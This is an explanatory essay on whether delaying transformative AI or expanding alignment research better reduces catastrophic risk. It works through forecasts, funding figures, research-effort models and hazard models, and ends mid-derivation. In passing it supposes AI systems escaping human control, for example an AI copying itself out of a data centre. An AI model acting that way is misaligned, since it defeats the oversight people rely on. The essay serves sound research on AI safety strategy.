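# Delaying transformative AI or speeding up safety research: how the two routes compare

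## The two routes and the date they both depend on

Transformative AI is AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who study its risks worry that it could also cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Safety research is work that makes AI of a given capability less likely to cause a catastrophe. Some of this research tries to train systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, which researchers call alignment, and some tries to detect or contain systems that pursue other goals. If safety research must reach a certain level before transformative AI first exists, its deadline is the date that happens, called the arrival date.

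Governments, companies and private funders have two ways to help safety research finish before transformative AI arrives. They can pay for more research, or they can try to delay the arrival date, which depends partly on how much money, computing power and talent go into making AI more capable. This makes the date a movable deadline. Either route can backfire, and anyone with a limited budget has to ask which one achieves more for the same effort.

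### Working faster

The simplest way to speed up safety research is to hire more researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 in non-technical work, up from 100. These are one author's counts, but even if they are off by half, a few hundred recruits would enlarge the field considerably.

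Safety researchers also need compute, the chips and computing time used to train, study and run AI systems. Inside an AI company, they compete for it with capability researchers, whose work makes systems more capable and so brings the arrival date nearer. Some safety research also makes systems more capable as a by-product. This capability spillover brings the date nearer too, which offsets part of the time the research was meant to save.

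AI that does research could matter more than new staff or new chips. According to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, spending on AI workers might scale far better than spending on people, because once an AI can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford without searching for candidates. But the same copies can also do capability research, and whoever runs them decides how to divide their work between capabilities and safety.

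Adding inputs to research rarely increases progress proportionally, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why. A producer who doubles labour, land and machines can double output by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them, because an idea needs to be found only once. More researchers therefore help only to the extent that the work can be divided into different tasks, done at the same time and then combined. Epoch AI applied this to automated AI research, but safety research faces the same limit. When one experiment depends on the result of another, a larger staff helps little, and extra calendar time may be the only thing that does.

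### Moving the date

Pacing means deliberately slowing or pausing the advance of frontier AI capabilities. A company can do it alone, a government can order it, or several governments can agree to it.

Limits on chips are one way to enforce a delay. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers. Governments would therefore need inspectors in only a small number of places. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, builds on this with a deal in which the US and China track chips and raise a shared limit on AI capability together.

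But AI progress also depends on algorithms. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, so rules for giant data centres could not avert disaster by themselves. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. A third guessed that heavy limits on compute supply would often delay AI by 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms were left free to improve. Nobody in the exchange had measurements that could settle the question.

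The remaining way to delay is to reduce racing. A developer that slows down alone may just let a rival take the lead. How long it can wait before that happens depends on its current lead, which is the time the rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. An agreement that slows both of them removes that worry if each can check that the other is complying.

### Differential technological development

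The idea of slowing some technologies while speeding up others predates the current debate. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, particularly any that make other technologies less hazardous. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and exceedingly difficult to make a ban watertight. A leaky ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on destructive nanobots that replicate in the wild could be terminal. People have more influence over how fast technologies develop and in what order, so he wanted to promote vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

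It may seem odd to a present-day reader, but he wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with other risks, especially nanotechnology. This argument works if the danger is about the same whenever superintelligence arrives. Advocates of delay think the danger would be smaller later because safety work would be further along.

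Bostrom later took up the objection that slowing a technology is futile because somebody will develop it regardless. *Differential technological development*, a compilation of writings on the idea, quotes his answer from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Even if every important capability arrives eventually, he argued, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He added that scientists almost never raise the futility objection against an increase in their funding, though it would seem to apply there too. For AI, the objection has somewhat more force against delay than against funding safety research, because other companies have a strong reason to take up a profitable line of capability research when one company leaves it, while fewer people step in to work on a neglected safety problem. The objection isn't decisive against either route.

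The amount of safety work finished before dangerous AI arrives is the rate of work multiplied by the time available, so the benefit of each route depends on the other. Suppose the necessary work would take ten years at the present rate and dangerous AI will arrive in six. Delay alone would have to add four years, and speed alone would have to raise the rate by two thirds. A two-year delay with a 25% higher rate would also be enough, since eight years at 1.25 times the present rate produce ten years' worth of work. Each added year produces more when more people are working, and a four-year delay adds nothing if all safety work stops while it lasts.

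Even while the work continues, a later date can help for three reasons. The forum post *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates them. Ordering is the hope that a particular safeguard comes before the dangerous technology. Delay doesn't help with ordering if that safeguard is equally likely to come first whether the technology is 5 or 50 years away. Distance from now gives more time for many kinds of efforts, including developing norms and laws that nobody has yet specified. Gradualness means many small steps instead of a few jumps, which leaves room for warnings and lets people do more of their work with a fair idea of what the final technology will look like. A delay can add distance but reduce gradualness. If chips pile up while AI software stands still, this overhang may cause progress to leap once the software catches up.

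Forethought compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates leave more time for money, researchers and understanding to accumulate. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates it would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. In Forethought's view, later dates also give authoritarian governments a larger share of influence and expose the world for longer to "state risk", meaning dangers such as pandemics and great-power war that add up each year until superintelligence arrives. On balance, Forethought judged the future, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, to be 30 to 50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with 2027, and 55 to 90% more valuable than with 2045. These percentages are based on judgement rather than measurement,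 and they compare worlds that differ in more than the date. If AI takes until 2035 because the research is hard, the final stretch will probably be slow too, but a treaty that holds back easy research for eight years would not necessarily slow that stretch.

### Forecasts of the arrival date

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but American and Chinese action delays it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, only slow it until the world is ready.

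The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026 from a survey that April and May, gives much later dates. The median AI expert gave an 80% chance that what the institute calls artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. On the same assumption, the median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% removes the assumption and gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% some time after 2050.

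The scenario and the panel are dating different events. The panel's definition requires less skill, because the system has to beat the 90th-percentile professional rather than the best expert alive, but it is demanding in other ways. The system must be on sale, it must outperform that professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. A company could have an AI capable of catastrophe in its own data centres well before any product met these conditions. Safety work has to be finished by the time the dangerous system first exists, so the panel's years are probably too late to use as the deadline.

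The panel may also have been cautious about the near term. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already close to the year-end forecast, though a benchmark of software tasks provides little evidence about how soon AI could do every office job.

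The AI Futures Project's own forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027. A company reaches that one when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters were reacting to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI itself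 accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They wrote quickly and allowed for modelling errors, but by the group's own forecasts, 2030 now looks late as a default date for superintelligence.

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The panel's question had no such condition, so its members had to allow for regulation and anything else that might intervene. The conditional forecast is more useful to someone weighing delay, since it estimates when transformative AI would arrive without a deliberate slowdown. But it is an unstable baseline for measuring delay. If a law moved arrival from 2028 to 2030, someone who had expected 2030 all along would see no delay.

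The choice of means also depends on the date. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, a programme to train new researchers would finish too late, and only people already in the field, AI labour or a quick agreement to slow down could do much. Forethought reached a similar view about work to prevent AI takeover, concluding that people who can contribute directly have the most effect if the date is near, while funders have more effect if they have several more years to build things up.

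### What the deadline picture assumes

Describing safety work as a race towards a deadline assumes one threshold of capability, with AI harmless below it and able to cause catastrophe above it. But the dangers could grow gradually, and AI may become able to help build a weapon and to escape human control at different levels of capability. The description also assumes one date, although other developers will cross the same threshold later, perhaps with worse precautions. If the first safe system does not protect the world from the others, meeting the deadline once is not enough, because safety methods have to reach every developer.

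It also assumes that failure is irreversible, which is why being late does so much harm. If people can repair the damage, a failure is still harmful, but they can learn from it, and work done afterwards still helps.

A broader challenge came from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced their new research organisation. They accept that advanced AI is transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. *The missing quadrant* gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but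 clinical trials take years, and somebody has to work out how to make testing faster before patients benefit. It describes the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks as technological determinism. It attributes this belief to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who look to slower capability progress as the main way to keep society safe.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the arrival date matters much less, and both routes lose some of their value. Alignment becomes one defence among several, of which they consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm from AI systems that many people will have. They grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They would use the time to reform institutions, which a calculation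 based on the rate of safety work and the deadline leaves out unless "safety work" includes such reform.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI has to spread through the economy before it can cause a catastrophe. A hospital cannot use a new system until its staff change how they work, but an AI that copies itself out of a data centre, or a terrorist who uses one to design a pathogen, needs no such cooperation. The argument from slow adoption is weaker in those cases. It still partly applies, because a pathogen has to get past laboratories, suppliers and public health services, where resilience would help.

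The other dispute is over AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. They published this on 10 November 2026, the same day Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast forward to 2027. The findings are compatible as they stand, since an AI can double the speed of a laboratory full of people while failing to write a good paper alone, but the 2027 forecast can be right only if that failure disappears within about a year.

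## Calculating what a year of delay is worth in research effort

Nobody knows how much work it would take to make transformative AI safe, though the example of a ten-year job with six years to do it used a known amount. It might take a few thousand researcher-years or a few million, so a comparison of the two routes has to start with what extra work achieves under that much uncertainty.

### Research on a problem of unknown difficulty

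Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Each problem has a difficulty D, counted in resources. Spending D solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Someone who cannot guess even the order of magnitude of D should spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude. They would think D as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 200,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

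ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

If y is a thousand times x, the range from x to y covers about ten doublings, and each doubling of total effort adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. If x is 1,000 researcher-years, the first doubling takes another 1,000 researcher-years and the last takes about 500,000. One more researcher therefore helps far more in a small field than in a large one.

Cotton-Barratt meant this as a starting point for people with little information, and he described cases where it fails. A job may combine a problem of unknown difficulty with a long stretch of routine work, so early effort cannot finish it. A slow method may be sure to work eventually, which puts a spike of probability at the top of the range. The problem may also have no solution, in which case he multiplied the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. If aligning a superintelligence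 may be impossible, this discount applies both to alignment research and to any delay meant to let that research finish.

When people discuss which problems to work on, they usually use tractability to mean something close to this gain per doubling. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines it as the fraction of a problem that people can expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. The post suggests that tractability varies by only two or three orders of magnitude among the problems people spend time analysing. A second essay by Cotton-Barratt helps explain why. He writes the value of one more unit of research as kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the effort so far and k is tractability. In his model k equals p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time effort reaches y. Because logarithms change slowly,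 raising y from a thousand times present effort to a million times, with p unchanged, only halves k.

His B is the benefit of having a solution one year sooner, which suits a malaria vaccine or a fusion reactor. But safety research has a deadline, so a method that is ready three years before dangerous AI may be no better than one that is ready a month before, and one that is ready a month after may be useless. Extra research then matters only if it brings the total up to the amount needed in time. The relevant z is therefore all the research the field will have done by the time dangerous AI arrives, which in a growing field is much more than it has done today.

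The model also treats all effort as alike. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. When an approach fails, that person cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. Alignment researchers are in much the same position. If most of their past work went into a few bad ideas, its failure is weak evidence of how difficult the problem is. Cotton-Barratt's method would then make them too pessimistic, because it rules out every difficulty up to the amount of effort already spent.

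### Letting the deadline move

So far the arrival date has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that researchers now do r units of work a year and that this rate grows continuously at g. By an arrival date T years away they will have done

E(T) = r(e^(gT) − 1)/g

units of work, or simply rT if the field stays the same size. Hiring raises r and delay raises T. Both raise E, so anyone can express a delay as the amount of hiring that would have the same effect.

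These figures are illustrative, not a published estimate. If transformative AI is five years away and the field stays the same size, one year of delay adds 20% to the total work done, or 0.26 doublings. If the field instead grows by about 25% a year (g = 0.22), the same delay adds 37%, or 0.45 doublings. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted a slightly lower growth rate, 21% a year, to the number of technical researchers, but the doubling of that number between 2022 and 2025 implies a slightly higher one. The delay adds more in a growing field because the extra year comes when the field is largest. A field that starts with 600 people would have about 1,800 after five years, and the sixth year alone would add about 2,000 researcher-years.

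| Years until arrival | Work added by a one-year delay, field of constant size | Work added by a one-year delay, field growing 25% a year | Delay that equals doubling the growing field throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 69% | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 20% | 37% | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 2.9 years |

In a field of constant size, a delay must be as long as the original wait to add as much research effort as doubling the workforce. In a growing field, a much shorter delay is enough. But the table assumes that growth continues through the delay, and the delay might disrupt that growth. If half the researchers left once the pressure eased, the sixth year would add about 16% instead of 37%.

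The percentages include only work from now on, while Cotton-Barratt's doublings are of all the work ever done on the problem. If the field has always grown at 0.22, its past work equals about four and a half years at the present rate. With that included, a year of delay adds 25%, or 0.32 doublings, whatever the arrival date, and doubling the workforce for the next five years adds 0.74 doublings instead of a full one. About 2.3 years of delay still equal a doubled workforce, because both add the same amount of new work.

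If total research effort is what matters, this exchange rate doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a small unit of extra research raises the chance of success by a constant divided by total effort at the deadline. A short delay raises it by the same fraction multiplied by the amount of work people do during the delay. Dividing the second increase by the first cancels the constant and the total, so the exchange rate depends only on the size of the field at the deadline. With 1,800 researchers at work, a week of delay is worth about 35 researcher-years.

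They would also have to agree roughly on the date. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to determine when AI will begin to transform the world, and that good plans have to take this uncertainty seriously. Choosing between the routes therefore means giving some weight to every row of the table. Delay is more attractive relative to hiring if the wait is two years than if it is ten.

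### The argument for buying time

In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many alignment researchers should switch from research to "buying time". They thought that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on the problem, and they wanted that share to fall to roughly 50%. The rest would talk to people in AI companies about the danger, build tests that might persuade a company to hold back a system, and turn abstract safety arguments into experiments that machine-learning researchers would take seriously. The three expected transformative AI in 5 to 15 years and doubted that existing approaches to alignment would work.

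Their main argument was that someone who delays AI by a year gives everybody in the field another year to work, while a researcher contributes only one person's work. The delay also gives a year to the best researchers, who they thought could be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. They also thought that people differ less in their skill at buying time than in their skill at research, so a middling researcher would give up little by switching to buying time.

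A formula from the forum discussion makes the comparison exact. If n years remain, p people do research, and one average researcher could delay AI by m years by giving up research, the switch is worthwhile when m × p is greater than n. With five years left and a constant field of 600, that person has to delay AI by 5/600 of a year, or about three days. If the field will have grown to 1,800 by the deadline, about one day is enough.

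The requirement of a day or three applies to each person who switches, and it rises as more people leave. Cutting the share of researchers who work on alignment from 80% to 50% reduces research by three eighths. With five years to go, a constant field would need three more years to make up the loss, and a field growing at 25% a year would need about a year and a half. These estimates assume that the people who leave are average researchers, but Larsen and colleagues wanted the most promising people to stay. If those who left had been producing only a tenth of the field's useful work, a growing field would need about four months to make up the loss.

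Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that each hour an alignment researcher spent trying to delay AI would gain 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. Spread over the roughly 300 technical researchers at the time, that is a delay of 18 seconds to one minute per hour worked, or one to four working days per year. They were still revising the calculation and had not published their working.

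Sceptics compared the number of people on each side. If about 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on capabilities, slowing AI looked about a hundred times harder than adding to safety research. Persuading one capability researcher to quit would slow progress by at most one part in 30,000, or about an hour and a half over five years. To match the benefit of adding one alignment researcher to the existing 300, the delay would have to be six days.

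One answer to the sceptics was that the 30,000 engineers cancel out, since they bring closer the deadline that both routes have to beat. This is correct about how much a day of delay is worth, but the sceptics were talking about how much effort it takes to get one. Persuading engineers one at a time is clearly worse than doing research. A law or an agreement that binds all of them at once could be far better, but the question is then how hard it is to obtain. Companies will also resist the two routes to different degrees. A company may be glad to adopt a safety method that costs little, but a request to wait threatens its income and its staff's jobs.

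The imbalance may also be growing. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, and that the number of machine-learning papers published each year doubled roughly every two years. The commenter guessed that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If capabilities research grew by 35% a year and technical safety research by 21%, the ratio of the first to the second would double about every six years.

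Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a different objection in his reply to Larsen and colleagues. He thought buying time was among the best things he himself could do, but that the world would get a lot worse if many people followed the advice. He argued that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it, and that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly helped them go faster. He also worried that campaigners would exaggerate or lie to win political power, which would drive away honest colleagues and muddle everyone's understanding of the problem. He cited environmentalists, whom he blamed for most of the opposition to nuclear power, as an example of a movement achieving the opposite of what it wanted.

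His objection matters because m in the formula can be negative. Someone with a 60% chance of delaying AI by a week and a 40% chance of hastening it by a week gains 1.4 days on average, less than the three days needed in a field of 600. Research can also backfire by advancing AI capabilities, but an ordinary failed project only wastes the researcher's time. Larsen and colleagues accepted that many of their proposals carried serious risks and would work only if done extremely well. Larsen thought the strongest argument against their position was that slowing the more careful companies might let a less careful one reach transformative AI first. Their best guess was that the careful companies had a lead of more than six months.

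### What delay costs to buy

The calculations so far estimate what a delay is worth, but not how much delay a given amount of money buys. Cotton-Barratt extended his model from single problems to whole areas of work, including lobbying for a range of related policy changes, and argued that benefits often grow with the logarithm of the resources spent. If that holds for campaigns to slow AI, each doubling of spending would add a similar number of months of delay, though nobody has measured how many.

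How much extra delay funders must get from doubling the delay budget depends heavily on the size of each budget, because doubling a small budget is cheap. Suppose they spend ten times as much on safety research as on delay. The money needed to double the delay budget could instead raise research by 10%, which is worth three and a half months in the five-year example with a growing field. Doubling the delay budget therefore has to buy at least three and a half months of extra delay. If the two budgets were equal, the same money could double research, so it would have to buy at least 2.3 years of delay. Other things being equal, the more funders have already spent on one route, the better the other looks.

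Published figures do not separate spending on delay from spending on safety research. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders last updated on 1 November, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The list covers both purposes, and one donor on it, Jaan Tallinn, wants to fund speed limits and off-switches for AI as well as technical controls. Headcounts give a rough idea of the proportions. The organisations that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* labels as advocacy had 79 full-time equivalents, about an eighth of the number in technical research, and not all of these advocacy organisations were asking for a delay.

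Most of the new money comes from one source, Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

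Research effort has probably grown more slowly than funding. On Manifund's figures, funding more than tripled in a year. If the number of researchers grew at its usual 21%, funding per researcher rose about 2.7-fold. Some of that money pays for compute, which adds to research without adding researchers, and some grants cover several years. But Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own work is limited mainly by a shortage of staff time. New organisations need time to hire and plan, and new researchers need experienced ones to supervise them. When people are scarcer than money, doubling funding produces much less than twice as much research.

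The headcounts may also be too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented on the field analysis that it counts only people at organisations known for AI safety, and so misses many academics and Chinese groups that do the same work. He estimated that his own centre had 18 technical full-time equivalents, while the analysis listed 10. If the field is larger, each day of delay is more valuable and each new recruit adds proportionally less.

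ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligence, has put the most explicit price on delay. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of success with $50 million a year and about a 30% chance with $500 million. That is a gain of roughly six percentage points for each doubling of the budget. The same rule would give no chance of success below about $16 million a year, so it can hold only for large campaigns.

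A LessWrong commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* complained that the only argument for the headline was a footnote in which ControlAI said the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. Miotti and colleagues do have a measurable record, including more than 300 meetings with lawmakers. They argue that the main obstacle is ignorance of the danger, and that a campaign against human extinction should cost less than an ordinary political fight because it has few natural opponents. But they also expect a ban to mean giving up economic and military advantages, which would give companies and governments reasons to oppose it. The meetings show that ControlAI can reach politicians, but they don't show how many meetings it takes to gain a month of delay.

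An extra $50 million a year is 2.7% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026. If research rises in proportion, spending the money on research is worth about one month of delay in the five-year example with a growing field. A campaign with a 10% chance of winning a ban would match that if the ban held AI back for ten months. With a 1% chance, the ban would have to hold AI back for a little over eight years. The choice therefore depends on a probability for which ControlAI offers little beyond its own judgement. The delays needed would be shorter if extra money bought less than a proportional amount of research.

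Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk either. One estimate in circulation is that each doubling of all the research ever done cuts it by 5 to 10%. At that rate, a year of delay worth 0.32 doublings would cut the risk by only about 2 to 3% of its present level through research, and doubling the workforce for five years would cut it by about 4 to 7%. Anyone who expects more from a year of delay must think that each doubling achieves more or that delay helps in some other way.

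Large funders may have private estimates. A discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (GiveWell evaluates charities) offers some reasons why they publish few. Few people can do this sort of analysis well, and it takes a thick skin to criticise colleagues in a small field. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the donor adviser Longview will get their money whether or not they publish, and publishing exposes them to criticism. The regranting platform Manifund did take part in one analysis, which compared YouTube channels about AI safety.

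Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much society should spend in total, based on what people pay to avoid other risks of death. Those figures imply that a person would give up about $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% chance of dying. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified even if future generations counted for nothing. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion, or about 160 times what Manifund expects for 2026. This supports spending more on whichever route works, but it does not help to choose between them, because the amount Jones recommends depends on how effective the spending is, and nobody has measured that.

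### Which years are worth most

All these calculations give a researcher-year the same value whenever it happens. Larsen and colleagues thought that years near the end were worth much more, because researchers will by then know more about the problem and the kind of system they have to make safe, and may have AI assistants. They considered it plausible that a year of alignment research with such assistants would be 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. If a field stays the same size over a five-year wait, an extra year at the end adds a fifth to its useful work when all years count equally, but doubles it if that year counts five times.

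How the delay happens matters a great deal. If a test reveals dangerous behaviour in a nearly finished system and the company stops, researchers gain a year to work with that system. If companies publish less and progress more slowly throughout, the extra time is spread over years when AI assistants are weak. Larsen and colleagues expected the second kind of delay to increase the number of researchers and the time for consecutive steps, but not AI assistance or knowledge of the final design. A late pause risks an overhang, and its benefit also depends on companies using the assistants for safety and not only to speed up capability research.

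Some people have defended faster progress now on the grounds that a year of safety research will be worth more just before transformative AI arrives. If a year at that stage is worth two years today, losing a year now breaks even when it adds six months later. They also argue that researchers learn more from capable systems than from weak ones. The trade is good only if somebody can be relied on to stop at that late stage. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment research group, rejected the argument. He doubted that anyone would get much time at that stage, because several developers tend to make the same discovery at once, secrets leak, and excited people persuade themselves that it is safe to go on.

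The value of timing was already under discussion in 2014, when a survey of 174 experts gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, by Ord, began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Long before a danger arrives, it is hard to see what form it will take, so people who start early may work on the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or do something others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

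Other work is better done early. A change of direction saves more effort the sooner it comes, and people who train early can use their training for more years. Recruiting can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on might produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended spending a decade building capacity and choosing a direction, and doing more research on specific risks in the decades after.

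That first decade ended in 2024. If the forecasts of transformative AI in the late 2020s are right, the time for direct research has come sooner than Ord expected. A delay would make slow investments such as training worthwhile again. Someone who needs two more years of training will contribute nothing if AI arrives in two years, but two years of work if it arrives in four. The formula for E(T) accounts for this only if g stays the same, but funders who expected more time might invest more in growth and raise g.

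Funders have to make a similar choice about when to spend money. In Cotton-Barratt's model, someone who holds back a dollar for a year earns interest on it but gives up a small chance of an earlier solution. With a fixed deadline, they must weigh the interest against the risk that the money is still unspent when transformative AI arrives. Coefficient Giving has decided to spend quickly. It values a grant today more than the same grant in two years because it expects other donors to bring new money into the field and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well. Delaying transformative AI by several years would weaken the reason to hurry, but it would also give early grants longer to produce results.

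The remaining complication is work that people can only do in order, which Ord called serial depth. He was less certain of this factor than of any other. The examples he knew from business had time scales of a couple of years at most.

Soares thought alignment needed far more. In a simplified example, he supposed that the problem takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If transformative AI is 26 years away, the field can succeed. If that date moves two years earlier, the field fails, even if whatever moved it also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work. Some of his colleagues defended research that advanced both safety and capabilities on the grounds that it helped safety more. Soares used the example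 to argue that they were gaining progress on the plentiful divisible work by giving up scarce time for the long pieces.

In such a case the exchange rate of 2.3 years for a doubled workforce no longer applies. If 24 years remain, no amount of hiring is enough, but a one-year delay makes success possible. If only five years remain, finishing the slow pieces would take a 20-year delay, and a one-year delay would help them no more than hiring would. Long serial tasks therefore favour a very long pause over hiring, but give a short pause little advantage. A short pause is most useful if the longest unavoidable sequence of steps takes only slightly more time than remains, as it might on Ord's estimate of a couple of years.

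Soares based his figure of 25 years partly on the history of mathematics and physics, where he thought fields often needed a new generation, trained on flawed ideas, to find better ones. He considered even this optimistic. AIs doing the research would not have to wait for a generation to retire, and if they can do conceptual work, they might get through the same steps much faster. Experiments that take months to run would still take months. The amount of calendar time that alignment needs therefore depends partly on how good AI becomes at the least routine parts of the research.

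## Hazard models of when waiting lowers risk and when it raises it

The calculations so far include what people achieve with extra time, but not what might go wrong while they wait. There could be a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, or AI systems already in use could cause a catastrophe. Researchers who study this trade-off describe the danger as a hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.

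Monthly hazards add up, so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of a catastrophe during that year is slightly lower, about 11%, because the later months' hazards apply only if no catastrophe has happened yet. In general, a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), and the gap between the two grows with H. A cumulative hazard of 0.69 gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, and each further 0.69 halves the chance of survival, so 1.39 gives 75%.

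### State hazard and step hazard

Whether waiting raises total risk depends on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished the danger of being in a certain state from the danger of taking a step. State hazard accumulates for as long as the dangerous condition lasts, for example while countries keep nuclear weapons or a company runs an AI system that might escape its control. Step hazard comes from each advance, such as training a stronger system whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and doesn't depend on how long the advance takes.

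Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose developers have ten advances to make, each with a step hazard of 0.02, while the systems in use carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month. If the advances take ten months, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, a 26% chance of catastrophe. If they take twenty months, it is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, or 33%. The slower schedule is therefore seven percentage points riskier unless people use the extra time to make the systems safer. If they reduce its cumulative hazard by a quarter, to 0.3, the two schedules are equally dangerous. With a larger reduction, the slower one is safer.

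A pause only postpones step hazard, since developers still have to take the same steps afterwards. A permanent stop would avoid those steps, but the state hazard would continue forever.

### When to take one dangerous step

In a simple model posted on an online forum in 2021, the only decision is when to deploy a superintelligent system. Until then, humanity faces a background risk of extinction from causes other than AI. Deployment ends all danger if the system is aligned and causes human extinction if it isn't.

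Let λ be the background rate of extinction and p(t) the probability that a system deployed at time t would be aligned. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until t multiplied by the chance that deployment then succeeds:

e^(−λt) × p(t).

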